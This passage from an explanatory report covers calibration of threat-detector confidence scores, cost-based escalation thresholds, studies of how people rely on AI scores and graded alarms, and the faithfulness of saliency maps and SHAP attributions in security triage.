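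The ECE is especially unhelpful when threats are rare. If one event in a thousand is an attack, harmless events make up nearly the whole average, and a tool can have a tiny ECE while giving low scores to most attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (text with hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model), uses synthetic data to show a related problem: the ECE changes with the share of attacks in the test set, even when every score stays the same. The paper therefore also measures the error on attacks alone. This works well for finding attacks that a detector confidently passes as harmless, but it doesn't test whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of an attack. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would show an error, because it gives some real attacks scores below 1.

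### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often produce scores that are too extreme, and temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Just before its final output, a network that separates threats from harmless cases computes a number z, the logarithm of the odds that the case is a threat. The score is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a constant T before converting them to a confidence score. Engineers choose the T that makes the actual outcomes most probable in a set of resolved cases that the model did not train on. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. For example, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The order of the cases stays the same, so the tool is no better or worse at separating threats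 from harmless cases.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of T, so it can't correct a tool whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to z as well as multiplying it. Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It maps scores to observed frequencies with a step function that never decreases, but it needs more resolved cases to be reliable.

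All of these methods rely on future cases resembling the resolved ones. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested this outside security, with a model that predicts safety from camera images. Darkening, blurring or otherwise disturbing the input cut the model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.944 to between 0.68 and 0.77. Standard corrections still reduced the calibration error, but worked less well than on normal input. The model's confidence also gave almost no indication that the input had changed. An X-ray detector on a new scanner, or a SOC model exposed to a new attack method, could likewise keep producing high scores that are no longer accurate.

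### When threats are rarer than in the training data

Developers often train and test detectors on data with a large share of attacks, because a realistic sample would contain too few to learn from. The confidence scores then reflect that share rather than the lower one in real use. Researchers call this mismatch prior shift, and it has a simple correction.

Take a score of 0.9 from a tool that is well calibrated on data where half the cases are threats. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Before looking at the case, the odds were 1 to 1, so the evidence in the case has multiplied them by 9. Where only 2% of cases are threats, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 49. The probability of threat is 9 ÷ 58, or about 16%. In general,

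new odds = odds implied by the score × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in training)

The table gives the corrected probability for several scores that are well calibrated at a base rate of 50%.

| Original score | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 50% |

Small differences in score matter a great deal when real threats are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, an alert with a score of 0.999 is more than fifty times as likely to be real as one with a score of 0.9, but a dashboard that rounds to one decimal place would show the scores as 1.0 and 0.9.

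The formula assumes that only the proportion of threats has changed since training, while threats and harmless cases each look the same as before. Harmless traffic varies a lot between organisations, so a SOC should check the corrected figures against its own resolved alerts. It also has to decide what counts as a threat. At the US supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks and about 27% came from all real attacks, including failed ones. A score of 0.9 would become 0.09% if only successful attacks count as threats, and 77% if failed ones count too.

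Few people can correct for the base rate in their heads. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which figures help people most. Sixty students used a joystick to steady a simulated drone swarm while searching its photo feeds for people, with help from an imperfect threat detector. Some students were told how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and when it didn't (its positive and negative predictive values), and others were told how often it was right overall. Both groups relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than students who were told its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, who would have had to combine those rates with the base rate to work out what an alarm meant. This favours showing the corrected probability and leaving out the raw score.

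Earlier findings are mixed. Du and colleagues describe a combat simulation in which people relied on an aid more appropriately once they knew its positive predictive value (PPV). They also describe a sonar experiment in which showing people the likelihood of a target did not help them tell targets from noise.

### How unlikely a threat is still worth escalating

A 16% chance of an attack may sound like a reason to close the alert. Whether it is depends on the cost of each error. If a case has a probability p of being a threat, dismissing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when

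p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected cost is 7.8 for dismissing the 16% alert and 0.84 for escalating it, so the analyst should escalate it even though it is probably false.

Correcting the scores for rare threats leads a team to escalate fewer events, while correcting the threshold for unequal costs leads it to escalate more, so a team that makes only one correction can end up worse off than a team that makes neither. With a 2% base rate and a cost ratio of 50 to 1, the right threshold on the uncorrected score happens to be 0.49. A team that corrected the scores but kept a threshold of 0.5 would escalate only events with an uncorrected score of at least 0.98, and would dismiss many real attacks. A team that lowered the threshold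 to 0.02 without correcting the scores would escalate events with a threat probability as low as 0.04%.

Severity ratings should also affect the threshold for escalating an alert, because a missed attack does more harm on some machines than on others. Suppose a missed attack does 5 times as much harm as a needless escalation on a test machine, and 500 times as much on the server that manages every employee's password. The thresholds are then 17% and 0.2%, so an analyst should close an alert with a 10% probability of threat on the test machine but escalate it on the password server. Combining probability and severity into a single score hides which of the two is high. The analyst may need to know, because a likely but minor threat calls for a different investigation than an unlikely but severe one.

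The rule assumes that analysts have time to investigate every alert above the threshold. In an overloaded SOC, time spent on a false alarm can leave a real attack unexamined. If alerts take about equally long to investigate, such a team would do better to rank them by p × C_miss and work down the list.

*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) found that users who adjust their own alerting thresholds often can't identify the best setting. They react strongly to false alarms, and the information they need is hard to collect. A security analyst who adjusts the threshold after a week of false alerts would probably set it too high.

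### The cost rule on recorded traffic

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied the cost rule to UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. They treated each network flow as an alert and used two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. They then compared three displays, each of which they represented by a fixed rule for escalating:

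- With a bare verdict, the simulated analyst escalates at a score of 0.5 or more.
- With raw confidence, the threshold is 0.7, on the assumption that analysts who see uncalibrated scores wait for high ones.
- With the "aligned" display, scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.0909, which follows from a miss costing ten times as much as a false alarm.

| Display | Classifier | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
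|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Logistic regression | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Raw confidence | Logistic regression | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Aligned | Logistic regression | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Bare verdict | Random forest | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Raw confidence | Random forest | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Aligned | Random forest | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the bare verdict, the aligned rule cut the total cost by 83% with logistic regression and 93% with the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir report the same pattern for cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But no people took part, so these results are about thresholds, and any display that led analysts to escalate at 9% would have done about as well. The comparison also changes calibration and threshold together, so it cannot show how much calibration contributed. The evidence that raw scores do harm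 is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the assumed threshold of 0.7, and with the random forest the raw-confidence rule had a slightly lower total cost than the bare verdict.

The aligned display also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, where the model is very unsure. Those alerts are already above the threshold of 0.0909, so the rule never changed a decision. Harmless events make up a much larger share of live traffic than of this benchmark, so a SOC that used the same threshold would have far more false alarms for each attack it caught.

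The simulation shows how much the choice of threshold matters, but it doesn't test whether analysts who see "10%, escalate" would keep escalating when nine in ten of those alerts prove false. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test this with 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners, but had not run it.

### What people do with a score

Experiments on numerical confidence scores have mostly used online workers and everyday tasks. In one of the best known, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), 72 online workers predicted people's incomes with the help of an AI. Showing them the AI's confidence made them follow it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. This improved their trust calibration from case to case but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

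A low confidence score helps only if the person can do better than the AI on that case. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of its low-confidence cases. Taking over those cases would improve accuracy if the person would get 75% of them right, but reduce it if they would get only 55% right. The workers had little to add when the AI's confidence fell because they had little knowledge that it lacked. SOC analysts can search other logs or call the employee, so they are often better placed to improve on the AI's judgment than screeners, who usually have only the image that the detector has already processed.

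People pay attention to confidence scores. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 online participants approved loans or screened job applicants. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of whether participants decided correctly, and high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8. When participants did not see the kind of explanation that raised accuracy further, high confidence increased the chance of a correct decision from about 49% to 73%.

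However, the analysis included only trials on which the AI was right, so deciding correctly meant agreeing with the AI. It therefore shows that people follow confident advice, but does not establish whether they should. A second analysis covered trials on which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Neither analysis included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores, which matter most in security.

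Confidence scores may help or hurt depending on the model that produces them. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 online workers to identify objects in noisy images with help from one of three classifiers. Some workers saw only the classifier's top answer, and others saw all 16 possible answers shaded by its confidence in each. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst, where it also made workers more likely to switch away from their own first answer. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its scores may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy.

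### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and changed only its confidence scores. In the first of two experiments, 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw the AI's suggestion and score, and then gave a final answer. The scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

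| Average score | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Shifting the confidence scores by ten percentage points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. People accepted more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when they were too low. Only 26% of those shown inflated scores and 29% of those shown deflated ones recognised that the scores were off, and trust ratings hardly differed between the groups.

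In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task after a practice phase in which they learned whether the scores were too high or too low and received feedback on every answer. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell, but under-reliance rose, and overall results did not improve significantly. Participants lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its scores. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although they were as accurate as before. People don't seem to subtract ten points from a score they know runs ten points high and go on using the advice, so a SOC that finds its tool miscalibrated should correct the scores before analysts see them rather than rely on a warning.

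### The AI's confidence and the analyst's own

A confidence score can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 online participants to predict incomes in three stages of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone in the first and last stages. In the middle stage they worked with an AI, giving their own answer and confidence for each case before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so its scores were close to well calibrated.

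Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's in the middle stage. After the AI was removed, it moved partly back but stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Participants' accuracy without help was about 64% and did not change between stages, so those who began less confident than the AI and moved towards its 80% confidence became more confident without getting better at the task.

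The effect was weaker among the half of participants who learned after every case whether they had been right, and in the last stage it was no longer statistically significant in this group. In threat detection such feedback is often late or missing, which would leave analysts in the position of the participants who received none. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised, had an equal say or made the decision itself.

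*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar effect on single decisions. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and their confidence varied less with whether its advice was correct. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a point or less on a seven-point scale.

People's confidence in turn affects whether they take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence participants had before seeing the AI's answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right on only 49.8% of questions. Together, these findings suggest that months of working with a confident tool could make analysts more confident in themselves and so less likely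 to accept its corrections. No study in this report followed people long enough to test this.

### Alarms with two levels or more

Many systems replace the numeric score with a few levels. A binary alarm has two states, such as red and green. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also divides alerts by how probable a real threat is, for example into "warning" and "alarm". Analysts using a graded alarm don't have to interpret decimals, but they still have to decide how to respond to the middle levels.

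Several older experiments favour graded alarms. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic for orders while responding to alerts about faulty containers. They had five seconds to respond to each alert and no other information to judge it by. All the alarm systems had the same sensitivity (a d' of 1.7) and issued 68 alerts per 100 containers. The table shows how often the students responded.

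| System | Level | PPV | Students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Upper warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Lower warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The three-stage and four-stage systems include a green state for containers without an alert. The students made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms, and the four-stage system did best. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly.

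This is a serious limitation for threat detection. The students lost two points for either kind of error, so responding was worthwhile only if an alert had more than a 50% chance of being correct, and they were right to ignore a warning with a PPV of 29%. If a miss were 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, analysts should respond to every level in the table. A SOC that introduced a "warning" level would miss attacks if its analysts ignored three-quarters of the warnings, as the students did.

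Other results are less consistent. Wiczorek and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people with graded alarms responded more often to true alerts and less often to false ones. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots monitoring air traffic did no better with three alarm levels than with two.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested binary and graded alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students had nine seconds per image to decide whether a bag contained an item such as a gun or knife. 30% of the bags did. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each accuracy level. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images where the aid was less certain.

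With the binary alarm, the students did better than the aid alone at every level of reliability. At 90%, their d' was about 2.8, against 2.56 for the aid. With the graded alarm at 90%, their d' was 1.87, so they would have done better to follow the aid blindly. At 70% and 80%, the two types of alarm did not differ significantly. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and binary alarms for reliable ones, but a significant result supports only the second recommendation.

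Zhou suggests that the extra messages cause confusion when an aid is almost always right. This can't easily explain so large a drop, because at 90% reliability only 16 images in 100 carried an ambiguous message. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and guessed at random on the other 16 would have had a d' of about 2.4. To score as low as 1.87, that student would have had to be wrong on about 14 of the 16. The students must therefore have overruled many of the clear messages too, even though "Danger" was more accurate in the graded version (89% of images labelled "Danger" contained a threat, against 79% in the binary version).

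The group had only six people, so one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced much of the effect. Zhou also recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a student whose accuracy fell below the aid's. The study's main finding about graded alarms is that accuracy fell below the aid's, so excluding people for this reason could distort the comparison. The result is a good reason to test graded alarms on screeners before installing them, but it is too weak to overturn the older experiments. Those experiments provide little information about people who can examine the evidence for themselves.

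Real checkpoints also have far fewer threats. If 2% of bags contained one, Zhou's 90% aid would be right on about 28% of its "Danger" messages and 3% of its "Warning" messages. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a hand search is justified whenever the chance of a threat is above 2%. Both messages exceed that threshold, so the distinction between them would not change the screener's decision unless the screener could rule out a threat from the image.

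## What saliency maps and feature attributions reveal

A confidence score doesn't show a baggage screener where to look when checking a warning, but a saliency map can highlight a region of the bag. A feature attribution can likewise show a SOC analyst which details of a login alert mattered most to the model. Both describe the model's calculation and add no new evidence about the bag or the login. Their usefulness depends on what the software computed and whether the result matches what the model did.

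### How software draws a heat map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The software runs the image through the model to get a score S for a class such as "knife". It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is how fast S would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For the pixel in row i and column j, the map shows the largest gradient among the colour channels c, ignoring the sign:

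M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S ÷ ∂I(i, j, c)|

If brightening one pixel by one unit would raise the knife score by 0.02, and brightening another would lower it by 0.02, the two pixels look equally bright on the map. The gradient also describes only small changes. The knife score may hardly change when a large, obvious blade is altered slightly, so the map can be faint where the evidence is strongest.

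Gradient maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, produces a coarser map from a later stage of the calculation. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers scan the image for patterns. In the last of these layers, each pattern k has a feature map A_k, a grid that records how strongly the pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

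1. Find how fast the class score y would change with each cell of each feature map.
2. Average these gradients over the Z cells of a feature map to get a weight for its pattern: α_k = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ over i, j of ∂y ÷ ∂A_k(i, j)
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ over k of α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose a blade-like pattern has a weight of 0.5 and a fabric-like pattern a weight of −0.3. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 2 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and lights up. A cell with strengths of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which becomes zero. That cell looks the same as an empty one, although it counted as evidence against a knife in the model.

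The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe used a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray image 840 pixels wide, each cell would be 60 pixels wide. The software smooths the edges between cells, so the display looks more precise than it is.

### A heat map and a detector's box

A detector predicts an object's position, shown as a box, along with its label and score, and a hand search can show that the position was wrong. A saliency map comes from a separate calculation of what influenced the output. If the detector boxes a knife but the map is brightest on a laptop beside it, the box may be right even though the model relied on something other than the knife. An analyst could not tell this from the box alone. A map that covers only the handle is consistent with a box around the whole knife because, as Simonyan and colleagues point out, a map may capture only the most distinctive part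 of an object.

Software can also turn a heat map into a box. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the areas above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. On a standard set of photographs, the top label was wrong for 30.4% of images, and either the label or its box was wrong for 56.5%. This was a good result for a model trained without any boxes, but a screener would need to know whether a box comes from a detector trained on boxes or from a heat map.

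### Dividing a score among features

Many alerts depend on separate features, such as the sender's address or the number of failed logins. A common way to explain them is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each one adds. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

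The calculation starts from the average output, called the base, and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it joins the known ones. That change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For feature i among M features:

φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

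S is a set of features that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The base plus all the contributions equals the model's output. With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

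For a model that simply adds up independent features, each with a weight w, the formula reduces to

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − average of x_i)

Suppose a phishing filter computes the log-odds that an email is phishing as −4 + 3 × (new sender) + 2 × (link), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In past mail, 10% of emails came from a new sender and 50% contained a link. An email arrives that is from a new sender and contains a link.

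| | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −4 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 | −2.7 |
| New sender | 3 × (1 − 0.1) | +2.7 |
| Link | 2 × (1 − 0.5) | +1.0 |
| Total | −2.7 + 2.7 + 1.0 | 1.0 |

The probability of phishing is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.0)), or 73%. The contributions are in log-odds, not percentages, so the new sender multiplies the odds by about 15 and the link multiplies them by about 2.7.

This display doesn't show whether 73% is right. If phishing had become rarer than it was in the training data, so that the correct constant was −6 instead of −4, the base would be −4.7 and the probability 27%, but the contributions would still be +2.7 and +1.0. An analyst who sees only the ranked features would see the same list in both cases. Wrong weights would also produce a complete and tidy list, because SHAP accounts for whatever the model computed.

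The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the comparison group were a sales team's inbox where half of all emails came from new senders, the new sender's contribution would fall to 1.5 and the base would rise to −1.5, although the email, the model and the probability would be the same.

Two models can produce the same list of attributions and still behave differently. Suppose one filter adds 2 to an email's score for a new sender and 2 for a link, while another adds 4 only if both are present. For an email with both, compared with one that has neither, SHAP gives each feature 2 in either filter. In the second filter, whichever feature is added last gets the full 4, and SHAP averages over the two orders. But an email with only a link gets 2 from the first filter and nothing from the second.

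### When features occur together

The short formula assumes that features are independent. Suppose every email from a new sender contains a link, while the averages stay at 10% and 50%. SHAP can fill in an unknown feature in two ways. The interventional method draws the missing value from the whole collection of emails, regardless of what is known about this one. The conditional method uses only values that fit the known features.

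With the conditional method, revealing the new sender first moves the log-odds from −2.7 to 1.0, because every email from a new sender contains a link. Revealing the link first moves them only to −1.4, because one in five emails with a link comes from a new sender. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives attributions of 3.05 for the new sender and 0.65 for the link. The table compares this filter with one that ignores links.

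| Log-odds | Method | New sender | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 + 3 × (new sender) + 2 × (link) | Interventional | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| | Conditional | 3.05 | 0.65 |
| −4 + 5 × (new sender) | Interventional | 4.50 | 0 |
| | Conditional | 4.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the link gets credit even though the filter never uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the main difference between the methods as being that only the interventional one limits credit to features the model uses. But it does so by running the model on cases that never occur in the company's mail, such as messages without links from new senders.

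*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right method depends on the purpose. An analyst asking why the filter raised an alert would usually want the interventional values. Few dashboards would include an explanation of the difference, and both methods produce lists in the same format.

Network data often contains correlated features, such as the numbers of packets and bytes in a connection, which rise together. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found on two real-world datasets that strongly correlated features and technical choices in training the model both made explanations inconsistent.

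### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). A heat map centred on a knife is plausible. But if the model actually flagged the bag because of a mark that one scanner leaves on its images, a faithful map would highlight the mark. That map would look implausible, but it would be more useful because it would reveal that the model could fail on every other scanner.

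Researchers test whether a saliency map is faithful by changing the input and measuring how the model's output changes, because looking at the map can't establish this. In a deletion test, they remove the regions that the map ranks highest and record how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied this test to a model that classified breast MRI scans. Most maps designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their test results differed widely. Averaged over the whole deletion, the model's confidence was 0.34 with Grad-CAM's ranking, 0.42 with the ranking from HiResCAM, a closely related method, and 0.51 when regions were removed in random order.

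Those figures come from blocking regions inside the model. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the regions black instead, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, against 0.355 for random order. The model probably reacted to the strange black patches themselves, so the scores barely distinguished good maps from random ones. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate model.

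Tests can also give conflicting results because they measure different things. Suppose a filter scores any email with a known malicious link or a known malicious attachment at 0.95, and an email has both. An explanation that lists only the link does well on sufficiency, because the link alone keeps the score at 0.95, but badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting the link leaves the score unchanged. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For triage, comprehensiveness is often the safer choice, because an analyst who is shown only the link may find an innocent reason for it and close the alert without knowing about the attachment.

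### Scrambling the model

The best-known check on saliency maps changes the model instead of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a model has learned should change if that learning is removed. In one test, they replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. In the other, they trained a new model on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

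Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed gradient maps and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A crisp outline of a knife from such a method would therefore not be evidence that the model had detected the knife.

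Later researchers disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified a more basic problem with the weight test. Maps score well if they change, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score while explaining nothing. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to a plain background, the background remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than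 the plain gradient map, the reverse of the weight test's ranking.

Researchers still use the tests, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to models that draw boxes around objects. The result can depend on how researchers measure change in the map. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after the weights were randomized, one map still scored 0.96 on a standard measure of similarity to the original, but the top 10% of regions in the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only alongside other evidence, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder's argument makes it hard to defend any fixed pass mark. Still, a map that stays the same when the whole network is randomized cannot be showing what that network learned.

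*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations from larger vision models were not consistently better at locating the relevant object.

### Explanations of security models

Most work on saliency maps and feature attributions uses photographs or medical scans. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four security models: two for detecting malicious Android apps, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. The methods often highlighted different features. For one piece of code with a memory error, integrated gradients highlighted a call that fills memory, while LIME highlighted a different call and marked the first as evidence against an error.

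The table shows averages across the four models. The second column measures how much of the model's score remained as the researchers removed the top-ranked features, so lower is better. The last column shows the share of top features that stayed the same when the researchers reran the method on the same input.

| Method | How it works | Remaining score | Same features on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
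| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one | 0.43 | 100% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes the score back through the network layer by layer | 0.45 | 100% |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to altered copies of the input | 0.58 | 35% |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values from altered copies | 0.82 | 28% |

An analyst who reopened a ticket could therefore find a mostly different SHAP explanation for the same file. The explanations vary because of random sampling, so exact calculations, such as the one for the phishing filter, don't have this problem. SHAP and LIME also work only if some of the altered copies change the model's verdict. With one of the Android models, removing features from a harmless app rarely made it look malicious, and Warnecke and colleagues estimate that more than 65% of the apps would get empty or meaningless explanations.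 These are mostly cases where an analyst wants to know why the tool considered an app safe.

The explanations were better at exposing weaknesses in the models. The PDF detector depended heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of malicious files and 6% of harmless ones. It also used features with no clear connection to security, such as the number of page areas in US letter size. The source-code model gave weight to semicolons and brackets. Attackers can influence explanations and, in some cases, make features of their choice look important without changing the model's verdict.

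In *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, a 2021 report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith, Bays and colleagues used Shapley values as the standard for an accurate explanation. They found that every method they investigated was inconsistent with the model it explained. To save computing time, the methods assume that features are independent and combine linearly. The phishing filter in the first example meets both conditions, but real security models often don't. Analysts rarely used the explanations in deployment, but developers found them helpful for checking that a model had no obvious biases.

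*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, though the correlation was only about 0.26. The sign of a SHAP value had no detectable relationship to the direction of the effect. If security models behave similarly, analysts should be especially wary of treating a negative value as evidence that activity is harmless.

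### Why network and file features are harder to read

A baggage screener can look at the region a saliency map highlights and judge whether it resembles a knife. This helps the screener decide about the bag, though it doesn't test whether the map shows what the model relied on. Security analysts working with network features often have nothing comparable to look at.

For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a SOC about alerts for reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for openings. The SHAP table listed three features: a protocol value meaning "No next header for IPv6" (0.18), a time-to-live of 254 (0.14) and a window size of 0 (0.09). The time-to-live limits how many routers a packet can pass through, and the window size is how much data the sender is ready to receive. An analyst may know both terms and still not see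 why these values suggest an attack. The values could also reflect how the training data was generated. The conventional rule shown for comparison raised an alert when one address sent more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second, which an analyst can understand and check.

The interviewees found the machine-learning alerts more demanding and thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyze. One said SHAP and LIME sped up their work by highlighting features they would never have thought to check. Many also wanted to know more about how the model worked as a whole, which an explanation of a single alert does not show.

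File features can differ just as much from what an analyst sees. One of Warnecke and colleagues' Android models processed up to 520,000 program instructions per app. For one malicious app, layer-wise relevance propagation narrowed these to 14 important instructions, while another method left 2,048. The source-code model replaced variable names with codes and cut each extract to 50 pieces, so an analyst reading the original program would see information the model never received.

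Features taken from the text of a log are easier to understand. In an illustration by Rastogi and colleagues, SHAP gives high values to "invalid user" and "admin" in a record of a failed login. But an analyst can understand a feature and still not know whether the activity is malicious. The unfamiliar address in the jsmith alert raised the model's score, and the analyst still has to find out whether jsmith is travelling.

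## How highlights and attributions change detection

A mark on an image or a ranked list of features can affect detection in two ways. People look more at the highlighted items and less at everything else, and they treat the highlighting as a reason to believe or doubt the AI's verdict. For example, a screener may find a knife because a red box drew their eye to it, or may mistake a comb for a knife because they take the box around it as evidence.

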